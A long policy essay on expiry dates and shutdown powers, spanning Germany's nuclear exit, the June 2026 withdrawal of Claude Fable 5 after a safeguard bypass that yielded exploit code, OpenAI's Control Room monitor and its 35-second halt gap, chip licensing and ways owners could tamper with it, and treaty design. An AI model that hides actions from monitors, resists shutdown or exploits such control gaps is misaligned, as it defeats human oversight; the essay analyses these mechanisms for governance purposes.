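In 2000 nuclear power supplied nearly a third of Germany's electricity. That June, Gerhard Schröder's government agreed with the utilities to phase it out, and parliament put the agreement into law in 2002. Each reactor got an allowance of electricity it could still generate instead of a closing date. The allowances were based on a working life of about 32 years, and owners could move them between plants. Owners had time to earn back their investment, so the agreement involved no compensation.

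A company can make an allowance last longer if it is measured in output rather than time. For example, EnBW ran its Neckarwestheim 1 reactor at reduced power, and the reactor was still within its allowance when the 2009 election produced a government friendlier to nuclear energy. In December 2010, that government, led by Angela Merkel, extended the lives of Germany's reactors by 12 years on average.

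The Fukushima accident came three months later, and Merkel reversed her policy. In June 2011 parliament voted 513 to 79 to end eight reactors' right to operate and to set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022.

The reversals cost the state money. In December 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out but found that some companies deserved compensation, either because they could no longer use all the electricity allowances promised in 2002 or because they had invested in their plants in response to the 2010 extension. It did not require compensation for the loss of the extra years granted in 2010. After the court found fault with the government's first compensation law, the government and the companies settled in March 2021 for about €2.4 billion. More than half went to Vattenfall, which is owned by the Swedish state and dropped its claim before an international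 tribunal.

Money spent in reliance on a permission can create a claim even when the permission itself does not. Drafters should therefore specify in the licence which investments the state will compensate if it refuses renewal, and say that all others are at the holder's own risk.

During the energy crisis of 2022, Chancellor Olaf Scholz delayed the shutdown once more, keeping the last three reactors running until 15 April 2023. By then stopping had become much easier, because nuclear power had supplied only about 6% of Germany's electricity in 2022, while the share from renewables had grown from about 6% in 2000 to more than 40%.

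Germany's experience suggests that a society that has missed its chance to stop using a technology can create another by first reducing its dependence on it. Suppose stopping costs three times as much as the harm it would avoid, but the cost falls by 5% a year. The cost would fall below the harm after ln 3 / ln (1/0.95), or about 21 years, compared with the nearly 23 years that Germany's exit took.

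The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's closure of nuclear plants after Fukushima cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, and the largest part of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution. A country that closes one technology before a clean substitute is ready may come to rely on a more harmful one.

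### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A much quicker exit took place in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

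The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company has an interest in playing down the danger, but outsiders could repeat its comparison with other models.

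The withdrawal went well technically. Anthropic cut off a model that it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the shutdown was complete by the next day. It was also easy economically, because the models were only three days old, too new for many customers to depend on them, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Withdrawing every leading model after several years of use would be far harder.

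The order's legal basis was its weak point. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, described the order as the first known use of export controls of its kind. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they were poorly suited to recalling a product. Americans lost access only because the company could not tell them apart from foreigners. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

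When the controls were lifted, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, computing power for government research, and staff to work alongside government testers. The company describes these promises as an extension of earlier cooperation, and they may well be good policy. But it worked out its response while its best products were off the market, which made it harder to refuse a request.

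#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9917, would create a statutory process for shutting down AI systems. It covers systems that took over $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if their operators offer them to others through an online service and earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a system running and cut off its users.

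The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after a "covered incident". The term includes an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor, interference with a lawful shutdown, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. A company that defied an order could have to pay $20 million a day. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would be denied if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The order would stay in force during the review. The company could also challenge the order in court. It would have to preserve the model so that it could be restored.

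The bypass that led to the June order would probably not have qualified as an incident, since a user had steered the model and nobody was hurt. The bill's emergency power requires an incident, so it could not be used to enforce an ordinary refusal to renew a licence either. For an expiry date to work, the law would have to require companies to use the same switch when a licence ends.

The bill directs officials to consider requiring companies to plan for moving to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The bill should itself require these plans, because having a backup matters more to a hospital or a bank than being able to shut the model down.

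### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI has built a system for halting models that it is still developing. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks jobs using models across the company's research computers and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) describes how a monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it detects a serious problem, it can send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions instead of checking every time.

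If Control Room breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. Like a sunset clause, it makes stopping the default, since the model runs only while something keeps confirming its permission.

In those thirty-five seconds, a thousand agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, could do nearly ten hours of one agent's work. The halt system is therefore most useful when a monitor spots trouble early. It covers only research jobs, as OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking its public products offline. OpenAI also decides when to use it, so a regulator that refused to renew a licence would still need the company's cooperation or a court order.

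### Chips that stop without a new licence

A government could instead put the expiry date into the hardware. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe AI chips that work only while they hold a valid digital licence. The process would run as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a permanent identity number and stores the licence issuer's public key in memory that nobody can alter. A public key lets the chip check the issuer's signature but not forge it.
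2. The issuer writes a licence for one chip, with a serial number and a set amount of computing, and signs it with a private key.
3. The chip checks the signature, the identity number and the serial number, and rejects licences that it has already used.
4. A meter on the chip counts the work done.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until its owner obtains another licence.

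Suppose a chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second and each licence covers 10²¹ operations. At full speed, the licence lasts a million seconds, or just under 12 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938, would use up 100,000 licences. If the issuer stopped signing new licences, a fully occupied data centre would stop within 12 days.

An owner could run the chips slowly to make a licence last, much as EnBW did with its reactor. Metering time instead of operations would prevent that, but the chip would need a clock its owner could not tamper with.

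*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate design. It seals the chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors all data going in or out. The second processor could block the chip unless it received a software update every three months or so. It could also require a licence only for very large computations. An attempt to open the case would erase the chip's secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

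#### Security and the power of the issuer

The signature and the two numbers protect against forged, reused and copied licences. O'Gara and colleagues note that someone with physical access to the chip could still tamper with the meter, get around the mechanism that slows the chip, or cut the power to interfere with either. Chip security has traditionally protected owners from outsiders, but here the owner may be the attacker, possibly with a government's budget.

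The issuer would also be a target. A thief with the private key could license any chip that trusted it, and an attacker who knocked the issuer offline for two weeks could stop every data centre that relied on 12-day licences. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. Nvidia has a commercial reason to object, but the risk is real. Longer licences would make an outage less harmful but a deliberate halt slower, so the drafter has to weigh resilience against speed. As a compromise, chips could slow down when a licence expires, so that existing services could continue but new training could not.

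Even an honest issuer would have enormous power, because it could shut down a company by not answering. Requiring approval from any three of five independent issuers would help, because no single one could then cut off a company or keep a forbidden project running. Petrie and colleagues envisage rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

Much of this has not yet been put into practice. O'Gara and colleagues described research on AI chip licensing as "nascent" in 2025, although Intel already sold processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

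The system would also not cover chips already in use. If total computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the mechanism, chips without it would still provide half the total after one year and an eighth after three. A legislature that wants this option in 2030 would have to require the mechanism well before then. Until then, a government that needs to stop a large data centre can have its electricity cut off or order the owner to close it.

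### Weights and agents beyond the reach of a switch

A company can withdraw a model only while it controls the copies. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with suitable computers can then run the model. No later order can recall those files. Law-abiding companies might delete their copies if the permission expired, but criminals and foreign governments would not. The AI Kill Switch Act largely does not address this problem, because it covers systems offered as a service.

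Taking Fable offline in June did not remove the particular ability that had worried the government. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer known for publishing its models' weights, was among the models that matched Fable's results in Anthropic's tests. An expiry date cannot control a model once its weights are public. Chip licences could limit the use of published models too large for ordinary computers, but would do little about small ones. The drafter therefore needs to require approval before weights are published.

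Stopping an AI agent does not necessarily stop what it has set in motion. If a company's agent orders goods from a supplier and reserves a lorry, the company can then cancel the agent's task, withdraw its password and confirm that the program has stopped. But the supplier's system has already accepted the order, and another agent there can still carry it out. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that none of those three steps establishes that the original permission has stopped having effects.

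Shutting down every agent involved would go too far, since the supplier's agent may also be working for other customers. Zhu and Wang propose withdrawing the original permission centrally, then having each outside service block new actions that depend on it. Each service would also account for every task it passed on before the block. An agent could continue if it had separate permission from someone else.

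In their tests, cancelling the task or withdrawing the permission centrally did not stop a scheduled action, but adding the barriers did. The tests covered only 17 cases and involved no real service providers. The method also works only with registered services that cooperate. If a service cannot report what it has accepted, the system returns "indeterminate" instead of declaring the shutdown complete. A licence could require agents to use only cooperating services for the riskiest work, such as moving money or controlling a power grid.

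### Limiting the power to shut down

Making a technology easier to shut down gives more power to whoever controls the shutdown. An official who can switch off a company's main product can also threaten to do so, perhaps to punish a critic or to win concessions that no law requires. The June order does not prove any such motive, but it shows how little an official might have to explain. The government put pressure on OpenAI as well as Anthropic that month, asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

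As with other emergency powers, officials should have to give written reasons, show the company the evidence (in secret if necessary) and state in advance what it must fix to get its product back. Lieu's bill requires a report to Congress and allows an appeal, but it sets no end date for the shutdown order. A shutdown could last indefinitely, even if the company had fixed the fault that caused it.

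An emergency shutdown order should itself have a sunset clause. It could expire after 14 days unless a court extended it, which would let officials act on incomplete evidence, but not rely on it for long. The June order lasted 18 days, so under this rule the government would have had to defend it before a judge. A refusal to renew a licence, however, follows a full review and a vote, so it should stand until the overseers grant a new one.

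## Making expiry work across competing countries

Even with a firm end date, an honest review and a working off switch, overseers may still renew a permission because of what other countries are doing. A country that lets its permission lapse alone loses the benefits of the technology while the risk continues abroad. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Their paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

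This objection is weaker when a technology mainly endangers the country using it. Germany could close its reactors while France kept its own running, because German reactors posed the greatest risk to Germans. A ban on using AI in criminal prosecutions would likewise protect a country's citizens whatever its rivals did. The objection is much stronger when the harm crosses borders, as it would with an escaped superintelligence, or when the benefit comes from being ahead of rivals, as with weapons.

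### A choice between two countries

Suppose two rivals, A and B, must each decide whether to stop using a dangerous technology. The first number in each cell is the value to A, and the second is the value to B.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If country B stops, country A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and nothing by stopping. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 2 each, when they could have got 3 each by stopping together. An ordinary expiry date doesn't help, because each legislature has good reason to renew.

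Country A could instead pass a conditional expiry clause, under which its permission ends on a set date only if inspectors confirm that B has stopped. B can then no longer get 4 by continuing while A stops. B gets 2 if it continues, because A continues too, and 3 if it stops, because A also stops, so stopping is now the better choice for B.

B will want the same protection, and two such clauses can deadlock, with each country waiting for the other to stop first. To avoid this, both permissions could end on the same day, once inspectors certify that both countries are ready to stop and have monitoring in place.

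Congress passed a similar provision in 1992, banning American nuclear tests after September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, which lifted the ban, although neither was America's main nuclear rival. The United States did not resume testing, but the case shows why a drafter should name the countries whose conduct matters.

The numbers in the table represent governments' beliefs, which could change. Scher and colleagues think that a race to superintelligence would be disastrous for the winner too. If continuing alone were worth 2.5 instead of 4, each country would prefer to stop as long as the other did. Each would still need to know that the other had stopped.

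### What verification has to deliver

Suppose a country promises to stop but continues in secret. If its rival finds out at once, the rival resumes and both get 2. If not, the cheating country gets 4. With a detection probability of *d*, cheating yields 4 − 2*d* on average, so honesty, which yields 3, is better only if *d* is more than one half. If getting ahead alone were worth 10 instead of 4, inspectors would have to catch more than 87.5% of cheats.

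Inspectors would also have to detect cheating quickly. If the payoffs accumulate evenly over time, a country gains by cheating unless inspectors discover it in less than half the time the agreement has left. When discovery takes four months, cheating is worthwhile in the last eight months of a fixed term. A good chance of renewal reduces the temptation, because cheating would also put the next term at risk.

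False alarms are the opposite danger. If inspectors had a 2% chance each month of wrongly concluding that a country had cheated, the chance of at least one false alarm in three years would be about 52%. Inspectors should therefore look more closely at a suspected violation before any country is released from the agreement.

A training run is much easier to hide than a nuclear test, which seismographs can detect from another continent. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would find large runs by finding the chips. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. Power use, heat and network traffic provide some clues from outside. Reasonable assurance would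 probably also require some combination of tamper-proof cameras, resident inspectors and controls in the chips, such as licences.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods have cut the computing needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a single H100 could do more than 16 can do today. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, a manageable number to track.

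A serious weakness in the draft's procedure for surprise inspections is that the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after a consensus decision by an Executive Council whose first members would be those two countries. A conditional clause could address this by treating a refused inspection as a failure to verify, which would leave the other country free to continue.

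A second problem, monitoring existing models, has grown since the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues wrote that these models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new ones. In November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies are now using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. Burnham quoted these findings from the institute's letter to a parliamentary committee (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Inspectors would now also have to check what existing models are doing, which Scher and colleagues expected to be much harder.

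### The nuclear treaty's 25-year term

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five promised to share civilian nuclear technology and negotiate disarmament in good faith. Under the treaty, a conference after 25 years would decide by majority vote whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, with no option to let it end.

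As the 1995 conference opened, many states without nuclear weapons were disappointed by the slow progress on disarmament. They feared that a permanent treaty would let the five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals forever (Kimball and Rydell 2020, *The NPT in 1995*). Indonesia and 13 other countries sponsored a rival plan to extend the treaty 25 years at a time, with the next decision due in 2020. But a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension had 111 sponsors, according to the United Nations record, out of 178 treaty members.

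Supporters of a permanent treaty could therefore have won a vote, but worried that a split decision would damage the treaty's authority. Acronym's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) estimates that as many as a third of the members might have refused to agree without concessions. That gave the states without nuclear weapons some leverage.

They gave up any later vote on whether the treaty should continue, which was their one scheduled chance to make their own restraint depend on disarmament. In exchange they got:

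- a stronger system of five-yearly review conferences, each with three preparatory sessions;
- a programme of action, which included completing a treaty to ban nuclear tests by 1996, negotiating a ban on making material for nuclear weapons, and the "determined pursuit" of cuts in nuclear arsenals;
- a resolution endorsing a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

Thomas Graham, an American ambassador, told reporters that the extension was legally binding and that the principles and reviews were "politically binding". Mexico had wanted the nuclear powers not to test until the test ban took effect, but France and China would promise only to "exercise utmost restraint". China tested a weapon four days after the extension, and France resumed testing that September.

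Governments finished negotiating the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force. Negotiations on weapons material have not produced a treaty, and the Middle East has no zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The states without nuclear weapons had cast a legally binding vote to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in return for these promises, which they had no means to enforce.

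The non-nuclear states had little room to bargain harder, because weakening the NPT would have made it easier for their own neighbours to build bombs. A group that depends on a restriction cannot easily threaten to end it. The rolling extension would have let them bargain again later, but the nuclear powers might have ignored that threat too. A stronger version would have attached a specific consequence to each broken promise, such as suspending some of the nuclear powers' privileges until the test ban took effect.

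### Exemptions for methyl bromide

Renewal worked much better for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil and stored crops. It damages the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015. Members could still request exemptions for critical uses, each covering a set tonnage for a particular year.

To justify an exemption, a country must find that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market and that users have no technically and economically feasible alternative, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. A technical committee checks the request before the members decide. Later requests are supposed to avoid any increase except in unforeseen circumstances.

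The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) tracks the exemptions through 2024. The 2025 figure comes from the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026).

| Year | Tonnes exempted | Year | Tonnes exempted | Year | Tonnes exempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
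| 2005 | About 16,050 | 2012 | 1,261 | 2019 | At most 147 |
| 2006 | About 13,410 | 2013 | 611 | 2020 | 82.9 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 2014 | 484 | 2021 | 69.6 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 2015 | 745 | 2022 | 43.6 |
| 2009 | 5,255 | 2016 | 658 | 2023 | 52.6 |
| 2010 | 3,572 | 2017 | 290 | 2024 | 3.86 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2018 | 244 | 2025 | 2.85 |

The total fell by about a third each year until 2014. It rose in 2015 because the deadline for developing countries had arrived and some of them needed exemptions too. By 2025 only Canada had one, for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island.

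Requests fell from 18,700 tonnes for 2005 to 1,460 for 2012, but members approved about 86% of the requested tonnage in both years, so tougher review was not the main reason for the decline. Having to reapply presumably gave growers a reason to look for substitutes, and each substitute they found made the next request harder to justify. Down To Earth (2004) reported that developed countries won their first exemptions that year by arguing that the chemical had no economically viable substitute.

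The same treaty's limits on methyl bromide do not cover quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, which kills pests in traded goods, so countries never have to renew permission for it. In 2024 they used about 8,000 tonnes this way. Critical-use exemptions, which did need renewal, allowed roughly twice that amount in 2005, but the uses they covered have almost disappeared. Part of the difference may be that importing countries often require quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, and some shipments have no good alternative.

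The exemption figures make the phase-out look somewhat more complete than it was. Only countries that apply for exemptions have to report their stocks, and the Panel thinks unreported stocks from before 2015 may amount to about 1,000 tonnes. Some users could therefore have stopped applying for exemptions and used existing stocks instead of switching to an alternative.

The Protocol also made it less attractive for a country to keep using the controlled chemicals alone, because members may not trade in them with countries outside it. An AI agreement could similarly deny advanced chips to countries that refused to join. It could also copy the Protocol's exemptions by banning the largest training runs but allowing yearly exceptions, each for a stated purpose and amount of computing. A developer would have to show each time that existing models could not do the job. The comparison has limits,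 because a good substitute removes a farmer's reason to want methyl bromide, while a developer who has a good model usually still wants a better one.

### Draft treaties on AI

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with no expiry date. A review conference would meet every three years, but its members would not vote on whether to renew the treaty. The Executive Council could amend the treaty only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI and agree that their methods work for superintelligence. The proposal leaves the exact conditions open.

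Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a treaty with no end date may continue after the danger has passed. Countries may also hesitate to join a treaty they cannot easily leave. Finke proposes a five-year term, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on these, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

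| Agreement | Term | Renewal or review | Notice for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years | Continues unless a member gives notice | Two years; the treaty then ends for everyone |
| NPT | 25 years, unlimited since 1995 | Review every five years | Three months |
| New START, on US and Russian nuclear weapons (2010) | 10 years | Extension of up to five years | Three months |
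| Scher and colleagues' draft | Unlimited | Review every three years | 12 months |
| Finke's proposal | Five years | Two-year extension or end | Four months |

Finke concedes that a fixed end date has drawbacks. Developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the last months preparing to expand, and lobbyists can plan campaigns around the date. Another risk is that the restriction ends by default if the members disagree. Finke assumes 33 members, made up of China and the NATO countries. If an extension needed all of them to agree, and each independently had a 98% chance of agreeing, it would have about a 51% chance of passing. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead. It would be safer still to keep the limits in place during a disagreement and let individual countries withdraw.

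The two proposals differ most on withdrawal. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so members could respond if an outsider started building one. Scher and colleagues want to discourage countries from leaving to race ahead. A departing country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters during its 12 months' notice, and it could still face sanctions, sabotage or even military action if it then pursued superintelligence.

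That would be a strong deterrent if the other members carried it out, but North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 despite the prospect of sanctions. A great power would be even harder to stop, and harsh exit terms may also keep it from joining. Finke's shorter notice is more realistic for a first agreement, as long as inspectors stay until the notice period ends.

Scher and colleagues also answer critics who think a pause of about five years would be long enough, perhaps because AI could do much of the safety research. They agree that a short pause might reduce the risk substantially, but argue that nobody knows how long the research will take and that early AI researchers might themselves be untrustworthy. These are good reasons to allow renewal, but they do not require a treaty of unlimited duration.

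Another objection is that the tracking of chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would concentrate power far more. Even if they are right, the surveillance powers could outlast the danger, so each country should give those powers their own end date and let them lapse once they are no longer needed for the treaty.

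### The Manchester Compact

Britain's proposal is much less developed. On 30 November 2026 Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will try to negotiate while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts can check their work, and AI serves the public good. The announcement contains no end date, renewal rule or withdrawal procedure. It also sets no limit on what developers may build, so it does not yet create a permission or ban that could expire.

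Burnham described the four principles to the committee as "the start of a conversation". The MP Liam Byrne welcomed them but asked whether AI companies would cooperate, given how much evidence Anthropic had removed from METR's report. Burnham replied that people in the companies were worried and had told the government that intervention was needed. Even if this is true, the companies can still withhold information from competitors and inspectors.

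There are also doubts about the diplomacy. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, points to American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Parliament is pressing the British government for stronger oversight, but the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks drag on, Britain could end up with neither an agreement nor a law.

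The Compact could still be useful groundwork for conditional expiry. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies, and experts with that access could help establish whether a country had really stopped. The duties to report incidents and admit inspectors should therefore be permanent, as with domestic oversight, while the G20 could require its members to readopt the technical standards every two years.

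## Renewing bodies strong enough to influence their overseers

Rival countries put pressure on overseers from outside, but the holder of a permission can also do so at home, with money, jobs or force. Ministers may keep asking to renew an emergency power, but the power has no money or staff of its own. A bank, a trading company or an army can use its own resources to defend its position. Legislators in Britain and the United States have had to decide whether to renew all three kinds of institution. In each case they eventually refused at least part of the renewal, although it took 65 years and a rebellion in India before Parliament ended the East India Company's rule there.

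### The Second Bank of the United States

Congress had already declined to renew the First Bank, whose 20-year charter expired in 1811. The renewal bill failed by one vote in the House and by the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate. The United States then went to war with Britain. By early 1815, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *The Second Bank of the United States*, the government was heavily in debt and had no national bank to help it borrow. In April 1816 President Madison, who had opposed the First Bank as an abuse of power, signed the Second Bank's charter.

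This charter also ran for 20 years. The Bank held the government's deposits, made its payments, helped it issue debt and lent to the public for profit. It restrained state banks from issuing too many notes. The president appointed five of its 25 directors, according to Federal Reserve History's *The Second Bank of the United States*.

In December 1829 President Andrew Jackson told Congress that the Bank was unconstitutional and had failed to provide a sound currency. The Bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, replied with one of the first nationwide corporate lobbying campaigns, which Campbell's *Nicholas Biddle and the Bank War* describes in detail. Between early 1830 and July 1832 the Bank spent $50,000 to $100,000 on printing. It lent about $100,000 to newspaper editors and perhaps $150,000 to $200,000 to members of Congress. Biddle also sent agents, some carrying bribe money, to the Pennsylvania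 and New York legislatures to obtain resolutions in the Bank's favour.

All this came to about 1% of the Bank's $35 million capital, and most of it was loans. In today's money it would be somewhat over $10 million, far less than AI companies and their investors now spend on American politics.

It is hard to tell how many minds the loans changed. James Watson Webb's *New York Courier and Enquirer* attacked the Bank, then switched sides after borrowing from it. But the *National Intelligencer*, another big borrower, opposed Jackson anyway. *The “Monster” of Chestnut Street* (Davies, 2008) points out that many legislators thought the Bank had managed the currency well. Biddle's defenders said that an editor with good security had as much right to a loan as anyone else. But Economic Historian's *Bankrolling the Republic* quotes one of Biddle's correspondents, an editor who begged the recipient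 to "throw this letter into the fire". Jackson's side had its own means of influence, including Post Office jobs for supporters and a friendly newspaper.

#### The early request

Biddle asked for a new charter in January 1832, four years before the old one ended and ten months before a presidential election. He and Senator Henry Clay, who was running against President Jackson, expected Jackson to either sign the bill or lose votes by vetoing it.

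The Senate passed the bill by 28 to 20 and the House by 107 to 85. Jackson vetoed it on 10 July. The Bank would have needed four more senators and 21 more representatives to override the veto if all the same members voted again, and it never came close to winning that many.

In his *Bank Veto Message*, Jackson objected to the Bank's exclusive privileges and estimated that renewal would be a gift to its shareholders of at least seven million dollars. The Bank's supporters had warned that closing it would cause distress because it would have to call in its loans. Jackson answered that four years was ample time to do so, and that the warning would be just as strong at any later date, so anyone who accepted it was arguing for a perpetual bank. This is a good answer, and it applies to any technology whose owner says that now is a bad time to stop, but its strength depends on how much time is allowed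 for winding up.

The Bank's supporters hoped to make the veto a winning campaign issue, but the plan "failed dismally," according to the Lehrman Institute's *Andrew Jackson, Banks, and the Panic of 1837*. Jackson beat Clay by 219 electoral votes to 49.

#### The credit squeeze

In the autumn of 1833, before the charter ended, Jackson had the Treasury remove the government's deposits, worth about $10 million, and use state banks instead. He had to dismiss a Treasury secretary who refused to give the order.

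Biddle responded by raising interest rates and demanding prompt repayment from borrowers. State banks and merchants who relied on the Bank had to tighten credit for their own customers, and the resulting slump lasted until the summer of 1834. Any bank losing a large depositor would have cut its lending to some extent, but Biddle also wanted the public to feel the loss of a national bank. "Nothing but the evidence of suffering abroad will produce any effect in Congress," he wrote to a colleague in January 1834, meaning suffering around the country.

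Biddle still had allies in Congress, including Senator Daniel Webster, who was also the Bank's lawyer. In December 1833, with the Senate about to debate Jackson's removal of federal deposits from the Bank, Webster wrote to remind Biddle that the Bank had not renewed his usual retainer. The Senate later censured Jackson. But the Bank's credit squeeze cost it the support of merchants, governors and some of its own directors, and in April 1834 the House voted 134 to 82 that the Bank "ought not to be rechartered". The charter expired in March 1836.

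The end date made Jackson's victory possible. In the three-body calculation, suppose the Bank's influence gave each house of Congress a 0.9 chance of supporting it, while the president's chance stayed at 0.4. A charter that needs renewal then survives about 32% of the time, and a permanent one more than 99%. With an end date, a powerful body must win over all of its overseers instead of just one.

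Biddle timed the Bank's application so that its overseers would have to decide when he thought they were weakest. The law should therefore set an earliest date for applying as well as a latest one. Drafters should also plan for the months between a refusal and the end date, when the holder still has its power but less reason to please anyone. The Bank's charter, for example, might have limited how fast it could call in loans.

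The Bank stayed open after its federal charter expired because Pennsylvania had given it a state charter in February 1836. Under the state charter it made riskier investments until it closed in 1841. State banks replaced it as the government's bankers, but no institution took over its job of restraining them. Economists still disagree about how much the loss of the federal charter contributed to the financial panic of 1837, since British credit and flows of silver also mattered. The United States did not create another central bank until 1913.

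### The East India Company

The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a monopoly on English trade with Asia. By the 1790s it also governed Bengal and other parts of India, with its own courts, taxes and army. Parliament renewed its charter in 1793, 1813, 1833 and 1853.

Britain's *East India Company Act 1793* extended the Company's monopoly for 20 years from March 1794, after which Parliament could end it by giving three years' notice. If Parliament did nothing, the monopoly continued. The 20-year term was therefore less a deadline for the Company than a promise that Parliament would leave the monopoly alone during that time.

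The Company had many allies in Parliament. The historian H. V. Bowen found that nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons between 1768 and 1774 held its stock. Some of its directors sat in Parliament, as did men who had come home rich from India. The directors also chose who got the Company's posts in India, and politicians wanted those posts for their sons and nephews.

This influence could help bring down a government. In 1783 Charles James Fox, then a leading minister, proposed to put commissioners chosen by Parliament in charge of the Company. The Company campaigned against the bill, and King George III told peers that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy. The House of Lords rejected the bill, and the king dismissed the ministry. William Pitt, the next prime minister, set up a milder system in 1784, under which a government Board of Control supervised the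 Company's directors.

Renewals nevertheless cost the Company something each time:

| Act | What the Company lost | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1793 | A little cargo space, reserved for private traders | Its monopoly and its rule in India |
| 1813 | Its monopoly on trade with India | The China trade and its rule in India |
| 1833 | Its China monopoly, and with it all its trading business | Its rule in India |
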